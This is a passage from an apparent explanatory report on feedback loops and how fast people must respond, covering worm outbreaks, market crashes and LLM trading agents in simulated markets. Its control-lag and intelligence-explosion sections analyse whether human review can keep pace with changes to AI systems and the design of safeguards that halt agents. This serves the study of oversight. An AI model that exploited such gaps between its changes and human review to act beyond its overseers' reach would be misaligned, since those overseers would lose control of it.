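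One of the two defences was content filtering, which blocks every message that contains the worm's signature. One signature works against all copies, so this is a single stop. At 10 probes a second, the simulated worm doubles every 13.8 minutes and needs 11.8 doublings to spread from one machine to 1% of the total. The formula therefore gives 2.7 hours to stop the worm, compared with 2 hours in the simulation.

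Most of that gap is luck. The formula describes an average outbreak, but a worm that happens to hit a few victims early stays ahead from then on. For random growth from a single machine, the worst one in twenty outbreaks is about three times the average size, which costs 1.6 doublings. With that allowance, the formula comes close to the simulations:

| Probes per second | Doubling time | Limit on infections | Formula | Simulation |
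|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.8 minutes | 1% | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 83 seconds | 10% | 19 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8.3 seconds | 10% | 1.9 minutes | 2 minutes |

(At one point the paper attaches the 18 minutes to a limit of 1%. The formula would give 14 minutes for that, so 10% is probably the right reading.)

The other defence was blacklisting, which blocks each infected machine by its address. Every new infection needs a new block, so this is a continuing correction. The worm dies out only if the average machine is blocked before it infects another. At 10 probes a second, a machine takes 1/*a*, or 20 minutes, to find a victim, which matches the threshold in the simulation. At 100 probes a second, the same calculation gives 2 minutes, while the paper gives 3 for a looser limit of 10%. A defence that works machine by machine therefore has about 1.44 doubling times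 to block each one, while a single stop can take as many doubling times as there are between detection and the limit.

Containment depends heavily on the ideal conditions. When the researchers had only the 100 largest networks filter traffic, the filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Even with a reaction time under one second, they could not keep a worm sending 100 probes a second from infecting at least 18% of its targets. The remaining paths sustain the feedback loop, so the worm spreads more slowly but does not stop. If 1.1% of its probes get through, it doubles about every two hours instead of every 83 seconds, which is still more than eleven doublings in a day.

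### Slammer

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft database software and infected at least 75,000 machines. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from traffic that reached unused parts of the Internet. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines. Code Red, an earlier worm, had doubled about every 37 minutes.

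Slammer spread faster than Code Red because its cycle time was shorter. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for a reply before it could infect a machine. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed, on average about 4,000 a second.

The published doubling time may be too long. The same analysis gives an early rate of about 7 new infections per infected machine per minute, so each machine takes 8.6 seconds on average to infect one other. Because new victims start infecting others at once, the total doubles in 0.693 of that time, or about 6 seconds.

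Either way, there was very little time to respond. Spreading from one machine to a tenth of the 75,000 takes 12.9 doublings, which is 109 seconds at the slower rate and 76 at the faster. *Internet Quarantine*, due to appear that April, had already analyzed a nearly identical case. Slammer sent about four times as many probes per machine as the paper's fastest worm in the table above but had only about a fifth as many targets, so the two grew at almost the same rate.

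Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards. The traffic was easy to recognise and used a port that little else depended on. But an hour is more than 400 of the worm's doubling times, and it had run out of new machines to infect after about 16. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the filtering relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the number of infections. A patch that Microsoft had released in July 2002, six months before the worm, could have limited it. But people were also slow to install patches. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most affected machines to be patched.

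### Growth that speeds up

So far the doubling time has been constant. In some loops a larger effect also grows at a higher proportional rate, and the simplest equation for this is

*x′ = c·x²*

Here the proportional growth rate is *cx*, so it doubles whenever *x* doubles. Growing from *x* to 2*x* takes 1/(2*cx*), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. All the remaining doublings together take 1/(*cx*), only twice as long as the next one alone. At the end of that time the solution goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity or blow-up.

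If the next doubling will take 10 minutes, a thousandfold rise will take 20 minutes, rather than the 100 it would take under steady exponential growth. Someone who sees that the last doubling took 20 minutes and assumes exponential growth will expect to have 200 minutes, ten times too many. Any fixed response time *R* eventually becomes too long, because once *x* exceeds 1/(*cR*), less than *R* remains before the blow-up.

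Early detection gains far more time here than under exponential growth. The time left is inversely proportional to the size of the harm, so detecting it at a tenth of the size leaves 200 minutes instead of 20.

The time to blow-up is twice the first doubling time only when the exponent is 2. With a smaller exponent, growth accelerates more gently, so the later doublings take longer in total relative to the first. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses an exponent of 1.39 to illustrate a model of AI systems that speed up AI research. In that example, the first doubling takes 3.9 months and the blow-up comes after 16.7 months, a little over four times as long.

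An observer needs time to tell that growth is accelerating. In one model, improvements arrive at random times, and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. The observer sees every improvement, knows the starting rate and the size of the possible acceleration, and must tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement adds 1%, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves ten months to respond. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months. These numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. A real observer would know much less, so detection would probably use up more of the available time.

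### Why a real loop does not blow up

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the equation above treats feedback as continuous, whereas a real loop takes time to complete each cycle. Each cycle adds a finite amount, so growth could reach infinity by a given date only if the loop completed infinitely many cycles before then. The cycle time would have to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit them all in. If the cycle time has a minimum above zero, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time, however much each cycle adds. Li and Gao's group prove a similar result for a continuous model in which improvements take a fixed time to deploy.

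This keeps the effect from becoming infinite, but a slow response can still be unsafe. Suppose an effect starts at 1 and each trip around the loop adds the square of its current size. It grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, so it passes a limit of 1,000 times its starting size on the fourth trip. If it doubled on each trip, it would take ten.

Accelerating growth also does not show that a blow-up is coming. Ord describes a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows faster than any exponential but remains finite on every date. If each trip around the loop instead multiplies the effect by a fixed factor, and the cycle time falls until it reaches a minimum, growth becomes exponential again. Ord finds this quite plausible for AI research. The ordinary time-budget formula then applies, using the shortest doubling time the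 loop can reach.

### When saturation removes the danger

The most famous forecast of this kind is *Doomsday*, which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted a curve to world population over two millennia and found that, if the trend continued, population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they used 24 population estimates and that, in the best fit, the growth rate was roughly proportional to the square of the population, which gives the equation *x′ = c·x²*. With 66 years left in 1960, the next doubling should have taken 33 years and the one after that 16 or 17.

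The first of these doublings came roughly on schedule. But population fell behind the curve from about 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), and the birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The date has passed and the population is finite. People chose to have fewer children and did not simply run out of food or space, so this was not quite saturation in the strict sense. Still, the case shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and then fail within a few decades.

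Saturation helps most when the ceiling *K* is below the tolerable harm *H*, because then nobody needs to respond in time. A worm that doubles every 8.5 seconds in a sealed network of 50 machines infects all of them in about a minute, but if the owner can afford to rebuild 50 machines, the speed is irrelevant. If the ceiling is above *H*, saturation adds surprisingly little time. In the logistic model, where growth slows steadily as it nears the ceiling, a ceiling of twice *H* adds one doubling time to the time available, and a ceiling 10% above *H* adds only three and a half. Dividing a network into compartments, each with a tolerable ceiling, can therefore help more than a faster alarm.

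Saturation can also be the harm. Slammer's growth slowed after about three minutes because the infected machines were competing for bandwidth. The worm carried no destructive code, and most of the damage, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), came from overloaded links and crashed network equipment. The worm disrupted airline flights, cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington.

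### Control lag

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a simpler comparison of times to AI systems in use. They describe a control lag, which they write as

*τ*(capability) < *τ*(response)

The left side is the typical time between consequential changes to the deployed systems, such as a new model or access to new tools. The right side is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place.

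They add that the inequality alone does not show that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover a change, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. The size and nature of the changes matter as well as their frequency.

The time-budget formula shows why the size of each increase matters. Suppose a company changes its system every week and a full safety review takes a year, so 52 changes go out during one review. If each change raises the possible harm by 1%, the total rises by a factor of 1.7, which an ordinary safety margin might absorb. At 10% per change, the total rises by a factor of 142, although the same inequality holds in both cases.

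Reviewers can keep up with frequent changes even when each review is slow. If changes come monthly and each review takes three months, three teams working in parallel are enough. Every change still runs for three months before its review is finished, so the risk depends on how much harm a single change can do in that time.

Postponing the deployment of each change until people have reviewed it removes the lag, because the loop then cannot run faster than they can respond. This also delays harmless changes.

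## Crashes in automated trading

Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can reconstruct a market crash in more detail than most other failures of automated systems. Some of the best-known cases were reinforcing loops. Others look like loops in a price chart but came from one very large order or one mistake that a computer repeated thousands of times.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered about two thirds of the loss by the close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report, which gives the times of the main events to the second.

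Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 on 6 May, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Such a rule is based on the idea that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

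The likely buyers of the first batches were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them from 2:41 through 2:44. In that time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly by buying and reselling. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed the program's earlier sales. The E-mini fell about 3% in those four minutes.

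Few other buyers came forward, so the fast traders began rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the fast traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. By then the waiting buy orders had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

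At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no order could be filled, and that trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens the day. Selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed, soon began to climb, and by 3:08 was nearly back to its level before the drop.

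### A loop in volume and a loop in price

The regulators did not estimate a loop gain, but the fund's selling rule implies how much trading each sale would have to cause for the gain to exceed one. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If each contract it sold led to *m* contracts of trading, including its own sale, it would sell 0.09*m* more a minute later. The loop's cycle time is therefore about a minute, and its gain exceeds one if *m* is above about 11. A contract probably doesn't change hands 11 times in a minute in an ordinary market, but it may well have done so in the hot-potato seconds, when the fast traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings. Nobody knows how much of that trading the fund's sales caused, so the real gain is unknown.

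The volume loop also can't explain the fall by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 in roughly the six minutes after the pause, about two and a half times as fast, but by then there were buyers, and prices rose the whole time.

A second loop had driven the price down. As the price fell, traders sold what they held or withdrew their offers to buy, so each further sale moved the price more. This loop seems to have been speeding up. The E-mini lost 0.75% a minute from 2:41 to 2:44 and 6.8% a minute, about nine times as fast, in the last 15 seconds of the fall. If the speed of the fall grew exponentially between the midpoints of those periods, it doubled about every 45 seconds.

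Two measurements can't show that the growth was exponential. Even if it was, the gain depends on the cycle time, which nobody knows. The gain would have been about 2.6 with a one-minute cycle, but only 1.016 with a one-second cycle. A gain that small is hard to distinguish from a stable market in any single round of trading.

The five-second pause lasted only about a ninth of that doubling time, but it still worked, probably because it stopped the loop completely and gave buyers time to see what was on offer.

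### When every firm's safeguard trips at once

The E-mini had begun to recover when a separate crisis hit individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. The E-mini's fall set off many of these pauses around 2:45. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, how much their firms had lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market altogether. Others went back to trading by hand and could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

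With so few buyers left, sell orders filled at whatever bids remained, including one-cent placeholders that market makers post only to meet a formal duty to quote a price. Many of the sellers were members of the public with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a share falls to a set price, so falling prices produced more sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their levels a few minutes before, including a few purchases at as much as $100,000 a share.

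Each firm's pause was prudent by itself, but like the booksellers' pricing rules, the pauses together had an effect no one had chosen. A falling price triggered the pauses, which removed the buyers who would have slowed the fall. The exchange's pause avoided this because it stopped buyers and sellers in the E-mini at the same time.

People eventually ended this second crisis. Most securities were back at sensible prices by about 3:00, once staff had checked their data and returned to the market. Their response took about 15 minutes, which was quick for firms with no common plan but far too slow to prevent the 20,000 trades.

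### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the crash of 6 May 2010 using the exchange's confidential record of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. Out of more than 15,000 accounts, they picked the 16 that traded most often while holding little, and called these High Frequency Traders. They then tested, second by second, how the group's holdings moved with the price, and found no significant change in this relationship while the price was falling. The slower intermediaries, whom they called Market Makers, did change their pattern.

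The fast traders normally tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before they fell, unlike a traditional dealer, who buys when others are selling. On the three earlier days, they accounted for 58% of the buying that used up the last 100 contracts before the asking price rose, compared with 34% of all buying at the asking price. A program that does this takes the last available contracts a moment before slower traders can, which matters much more when a market is running out of buyers than when it is deep. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else.

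The fast traders had a fixed limit on how much they would hold. Together with the Market Makers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. This was several times more than the intermediaries would hold, so they could slow the fall only to a limited extent. Traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares took up most of the difference, which spread the fall to the stock market.

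People still disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business doubted the regulators' account, and suggested that the hot-potato trading might be a distraction. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market data firm Nanex argues that the program placed only orders that waited for buyers, which would have pushed the price down less. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were of this kind. Either way, the program was one of several large sellers in a market that had already lost more than half its buy orders.

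### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a faulty software update. Lists of runaway algorithms often include the case alongside the flash crash. The fullest account is the SEC's settled enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight admitted the agency's jurisdiction but neither admitted nor denied the order's other findings.

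Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July technicians installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. That server still held a routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg kept sending smaller orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system registered that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the router.

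The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not show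 it.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and Power Peg started up on those servers too.

The router repeated orders at machine speed and people were slow to stop it, but the failure did not grow through feedback. The trades moved prices, by more than 10% in 37 of the companies, but the SEC order does not say that these moves made the router send more orders. It would have kept sending them even if prices had not moved. The fault was a missing balancing loop, since the counter that should have ended each order no longer did. The order rate jumped only once, because of the technicians' attempted repair.

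How much a quicker response saves depends on whether the loss grows steadily or exponentially. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so stopping the router in half the time would have saved roughly half the money. If the loss had instead doubled every five minutes, stopping in half the time would have cut it to less than a twentieth. Someone who looks only for exponential growth would miss a fault like Knight's.

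Knight had an earlier, smaller failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that the firm fixed that problem but did not consider more broadly how to stop a faulty system from sending bad orders.

### Price swings shorter than 1.5 seconds

Crashes like that of 2010 may be rare, but there may be many smaller ones that end before anyone can see them. The best-known attempt to count them is *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013). The group's 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, reports 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, or around a dozen per trading day. It defines a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in a share's price in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten downward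 ticks and no upward ones in between. A spike is an equivalent rise.

Johnson and colleagues then looked at the distribution of event sizes. For events lasting more than about a second, sizes followed a power law, the usual pattern in markets, in which large moves are rarer than small ones in a regular proportion. When they included shorter events, the pattern broke down at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers therefore inferred that markets enter an "all-machine phase" below about a second, where people can no longer influence the price.

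Johnson and his colleagues attribute crashes in automated trading to crowding, in which many programs make the same trade at once. In their model, each trader picks from a limited set of strategies the one that has done best lately. If there are more strategies than traders, the traders spread out, their buying and selling largely cancel, and price swings grow with the square root of the number of traders. Programs that have to act within milliseconds must be simple, so there are fewer strategies than traders and crowding occurs. Price swings then grow in proportion to the number of traders, so a hundred times as many traders produce swings a hundred times as large, instead of ten times. In a University of Miami release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called such groups of programs "cyber mobs".

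The data did not identify the traders, so Johnson and colleagues inferred the mobs from the shape of a distribution. They acknowledged that they might need the traders' identities to distinguish their explanation from others.

### One order or many

A single large sell order can also make a price tick down ten times in a few milliseconds. The order uses up the best offer to buy, then the next best, and so on, and each step appears in the record as a separate trade at a lower price. On a chart, this looks just like a rapid exchange between programs.

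In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied these crashes in the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. They blamed how US rules work in a market split among many exchanges, especially the rules' allowance for intermarket sweep orders. These orders let a trader trade on several exchanges at once without waiting for each exchange to check the others for a better price. Because the rules protect only the best price at each exchange, a large enough order can also be filled at the worse prices behind it.

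*Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) tests whether one order or many small ones caused 5,529 events in the shares of the S&P 500 in 2007 and 2008. It measures the largest single jump in the best available price during each event, because many small orders should move the price in many small steps. One order moved the price by at least 0.5% in 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, one order crossed the 0.8% threshold by itself. Goldman Sachs shares, whose list of waiting orders had many gaps, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares, which had a dense list, had nine.

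Their timestamps went only to the second, a real weakness in a study of milliseconds. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, repeated the test with much finer timing on 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021. Again, a single jump often made up most of the move. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before an event began, and most events came just after the market's opening or its close, when few orders are waiting. Henrichs and colleagues read this as a sign of brief shortages of buyers or sellers rather than of programs reacting to each other, but they do not rule out other causes.

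This evidence weakens the case for an all-machine phase but does not refute it. Perhaps half of the events were each caused by a single large order, so feedback could still be behind many of the rest. The large orders may also have come from programs. But not all of the 18,520 events were runaway loops, and the break near 650 milliseconds may have nothing to do with human reflexes, because events caused by a single order end almost at once and would cluster at the short end of the scale anyway.

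Fast traders may reduce the number of crashes. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found little evidence that fast traders cause extreme price moves. When a single share made an extreme move, fast traders on average took the other side, buying when slower traders were rushing to sell. When several shares made extreme moves together, fast traders took more liquidity from the market than they supplied. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019), in *High-Frequency Traders and Flash Events*, called fast traders' behaviour around 1.5-second crashes on the Nasdaq exchange "ambiguous".

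The result of Brogaard and colleagues fits the crash of 6 May 2010 well. The same trading programs can keep the loop gain below one through many small shocks, then stop doing so in a shock that hits the whole market. A long record of calm markets is therefore weak evidence of how markets will behave in a general panic.

### Forced selling in October 2025

The clearest recent example of a reinforcing loop in a market comes from cryptocurrencies, which many traders buy with borrowed money, putting up a deposit as security. If the price falls enough to threaten the deposit, the exchange's software sells the position at once, without asking the trader. The sale lowers the price, which puts other traders' deposits at risk.

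The gain of this loop depends on how many traders have borrowed and how many buyers there are. Suppose each 1% fall forces $100 million of sales, and $200 million of sales pushes the price down by 1%. The gain is 0.5, and an initial fall of 5% grows to 10%. If half the buyers leave, $100 million of sales pushes the price down by 1%. The gain is then 1, and the fall continues until no positions are left to sell.

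On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices dropped sharply. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion in forced closures of trading positions over 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. That figure includes the borrowed part of each position, so it overstates what the traders lost. It may also miss some closures, since not every exchange published all of them. The total combines sales that the news alone would have forced with sales set off by earlier forced sales, so it can't be used to estimate the gain of the feedback loop.

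Saturation ended this loop, as it must end any loop like it. Once the software has closed the positions with thin deposits, a further fall in price forces fewer sales. This came too late for the traders whose positions it had already closed, because they no longer owned anything that would gain value if the price recovered.

### What markets have that other systems may lack

Some of these lessons apply to AI systems outside finance. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the fund's program relied on a proxy. It used trading volume to judge whether buyers were present, and volume stopped being a reliable sign of that during the crash. The firms' simultaneous pauses suggest that giving thousands of AI agents the same safeguard is risky if other systems need those agents to keep running. But most of the programs in these cases followed fairly simple rules, so the cases are weaker evidence about trading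 agents built on language models, which can change their approach while running.

Markets also have features that make a crash easier to detect and stop. The price is a single number that everyone can see. The E-mini traded on one exchange, which could halt all trading in it at once. A group of AI agents working through many companies' servers may have no single number to monitor and no single place where they can all be stopped.

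Buyers also help share prices recover. An investor who thinks a company is worth $40 a share will buy at $20, so a fall that has nothing to do with the company tends to attract buyers once they have time to look. This recovery is less dependable than the rebound of 2010 suggests. Fewer than 40% of the events that Braun and colleagues studied recovered completely within the next 100 trades, and about 30% made up less than a fifth of the move. If an AI agent deletes files or publishes private data, no one similarly profits from undoing the damage.

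The exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 6 May that same evening, which was possible because each trade is an entry in a ledger with a known party on each side. They chose to cancel only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so someone who had sold at half price got nothing back. Knight, too, had to bear its loss. A disease outbreak, a leaked password or a damaged power station cannot be cancelled this way, so all protection against them has to come before the harm is done.

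## AI trading agents in simulated markets

A trading agent built on a large language model reads prices and news and decides each time whether to buy, sell or hold, unlike the simpler programs behind the crashes of 2010 and 2012. These agents don't yet trade enough for their effects to show clearly in market data, so researchers have mostly studied them in simulated markets.

### Why agents agree

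A selling loop has a higher gain when more traders sell together. Suppose 1,000 agents trade a share, and if all of them sold after a 1% fall, their sales would push the price down another 0.8%, a gain of 0.8. An initial 5% fall would then grow to 25%. If three quarters sold and the rest bought, the gain would be 0.4 and the fall would grow to 8.3%. If half sold and half bought, their orders would cancel and the fall would stay at 5%.

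Agents that run on the same language model are likely to buy or sell at the same time, and agents that run on different companies' models may too. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They excluded the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its value, since that part pushes the price towards that value. The rest was still correlated across models. As more models were averaged together, the variance of the average levelled off at 0.010, about half that of a single model, whereas it would have kept falling towards zero if the models had been independent.

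More capable models agreed with each other more. Two models from the same company did not agree significantly more than two from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may give less variety than it seems to. The evidence is thin, because all 21 pairs came from the same seven models. Ross and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data, or training models to give answers people prefer, could explain the agreement, but they did not test either idea.

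Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, used their estimate to calculate how many independent investors a whole industry of AI advisers is equivalent to. With one company handling 80.5% of chatbot use, the industry is equivalent to about two independent investors, however many clients the advisers have. Spreading the clients evenly over any number of companies would raise this to at most 3.5.

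### One headline and 400 agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) began by measuring how three models would trade a holding of 300 shares. After an alarming headline, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and nearly every sale was of the whole holding. Without a headline, Luna did nothing, while DeepSeek usually sold after a large price fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a price fall, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money.

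Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in one share, second by second, with up to 800 agents that bought and sold at these measured rates. Each agent decided every 240 seconds, about as long as one published trading design takes to reach a decision, and the agents decided at different moments. The share was always worth $100. Other traders knew this and bought 80 shares a second for each dollar the price was below $100. Wang and Saxena ran most settings 50 times and counted any fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

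A single false headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and 92% of runs with 200. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run regardless of the model, and the price fell by about 9.6% on average.

Those 400 agents held 120,000 shares. When an ordinary seller sold the same number over ten minutes in the same market, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because they sold within about four minutes. The price stops falling roughly where buyers take shares as fast as sellers offer them. That point is $2.50 below the true value at the ordinary seller's rate of 200 shares a second, and $6.25 below at the agents' rate of about 500. The rest of the agents' 9.6% drop probably came from agents selling their whole holdings in clumps while the simulated market grew thinner, as real markets do in a panic.

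Luna's agents crashed the market because they all had the same reason to sell at the same time. The crash was not a runaway loop, because the agents ignored falling prices and so could not react to one another's sales.

### A fall that feeds on itself

DeepSeek's tendency to sell at a loss does create a feedback loop, even without a false headline. Wang and Saxena added a seller large enough to cause a fall like the one in 2010. Without agents, this seller pushed the price down 9.2%. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 17.3%, because the initial drop put the agents' holdings at a loss and they sold, pushing the price lower. The same number of Gemini agents added only 1.6 percentage points to the fall, and Luna agents added nothing.

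Here is the same fall with 400 agents under different conditions. Except in the mixed case, all the agents use DeepSeek:

| Condition | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| No agents | 9.2% |
| Decisions every 240 seconds | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 35.9% |
| Each agent on its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 12.8% |
| Standard exchange pause in force | 12.9% |
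| Trading halt and loss limits outside the model | 9.2% |

Making the agents four times as fast raises their contribution from 8 to 27 percentage points, so a faster model offers no protection if it reaches the same decision to sell.

### Which safeguards worked

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band around its recent average. In 300 simulated runs with the false headline and either 200 or 400 agents, this rule never paused trading. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the band fell along with the price.

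Wang and Saxena also tested two controls that act without waiting for the language model. One froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The other stopped any agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full holding. Together, the two controls kept the agents from deepening the 2010-sized fall and cut the fall after the headline from 9.6% to 1.1%.

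A loss limit has to stop the agent from trading rather than sell its shares. With stop-loss orders, which sell automatically, at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, in the same kind of cascade as the forced selling of October 2025.

A halt keeps investors from selling, but in the simulation it helped them even when the bad news was true. When the share's true value fell 8%, agents without controls pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. The drawback is that the halt also stopped trading in hours when nothing was wrong, 0.6 times an hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times an hour with Gemini agents.

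### Why shared rules mattered more than shared models

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated automated wealth management using shares in 20 large American companies. Each client's agent assesses the shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Half the agents cut their holdings when markets become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings after a 15% loss.

In the simplest version, where price falls in proportion to sales, the usual multiplier of 1/(1 − *g*) applies, and the loop gain *g* is the product of four numbers:

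*g = s × f × r × m*

Here *s* is the agents' share of the market, *f* is the fraction of their money that follows an automatic selling rule, *r* is the percentage of that money they sell for each 1% fall, and *m* is the percentage by which prices fall when 1% of the market is sold. Suppose agents hold 10% of the market, all their money follows the rule, they sell 1.2% of it for each 1% fall, and *m* is 5. Then *g* is 0.6, and an initial fall of 4% grows to 10%. If nothing else changed, the loop would run away once the agents held a sixth of the market.

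The full model is less alarming and produced no runaway loop at any realistic share of the market. It assumes a pattern common in market data, in which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, so the gain drops as selling grows. Even when Kohli dropped this assumption, gave every agent a selling rule and let agents hold 20% of the market, the estimated gain was only 0.06. The worst falls came mainly from many agents selling at once, and little from their reactions to one another. At a 5% share of the market, the agents' trading caused a five-day fall of 1.4% or more about 1% of the time.

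Using the same language model for every agent did not make these market-wide falls worse. An agent that likes one stock buys it and sells others, so agents with the same opinions crowd into the same stocks but take little money out of the overall market. A market-wide fall requires agents to cut their total holdings together, which the risk rules made them do. Wang and Saxena's market could not show the difference between crowding into the same stocks and leaving the market, because it had only one stock and agents who sold it had nothing else to buy.

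The effect of a forecasting error also depends on how many agents share it. When Kohli made every agent's forecasts too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how clients were divided among companies. When the error affected only one company's model, the market fell by 1.05% if that company served 80% of clients and by 0.19% if it served 10%.

Kohli's remedies changed the worst falls as follows:

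| Change | Effect on the worst falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model suppliers instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
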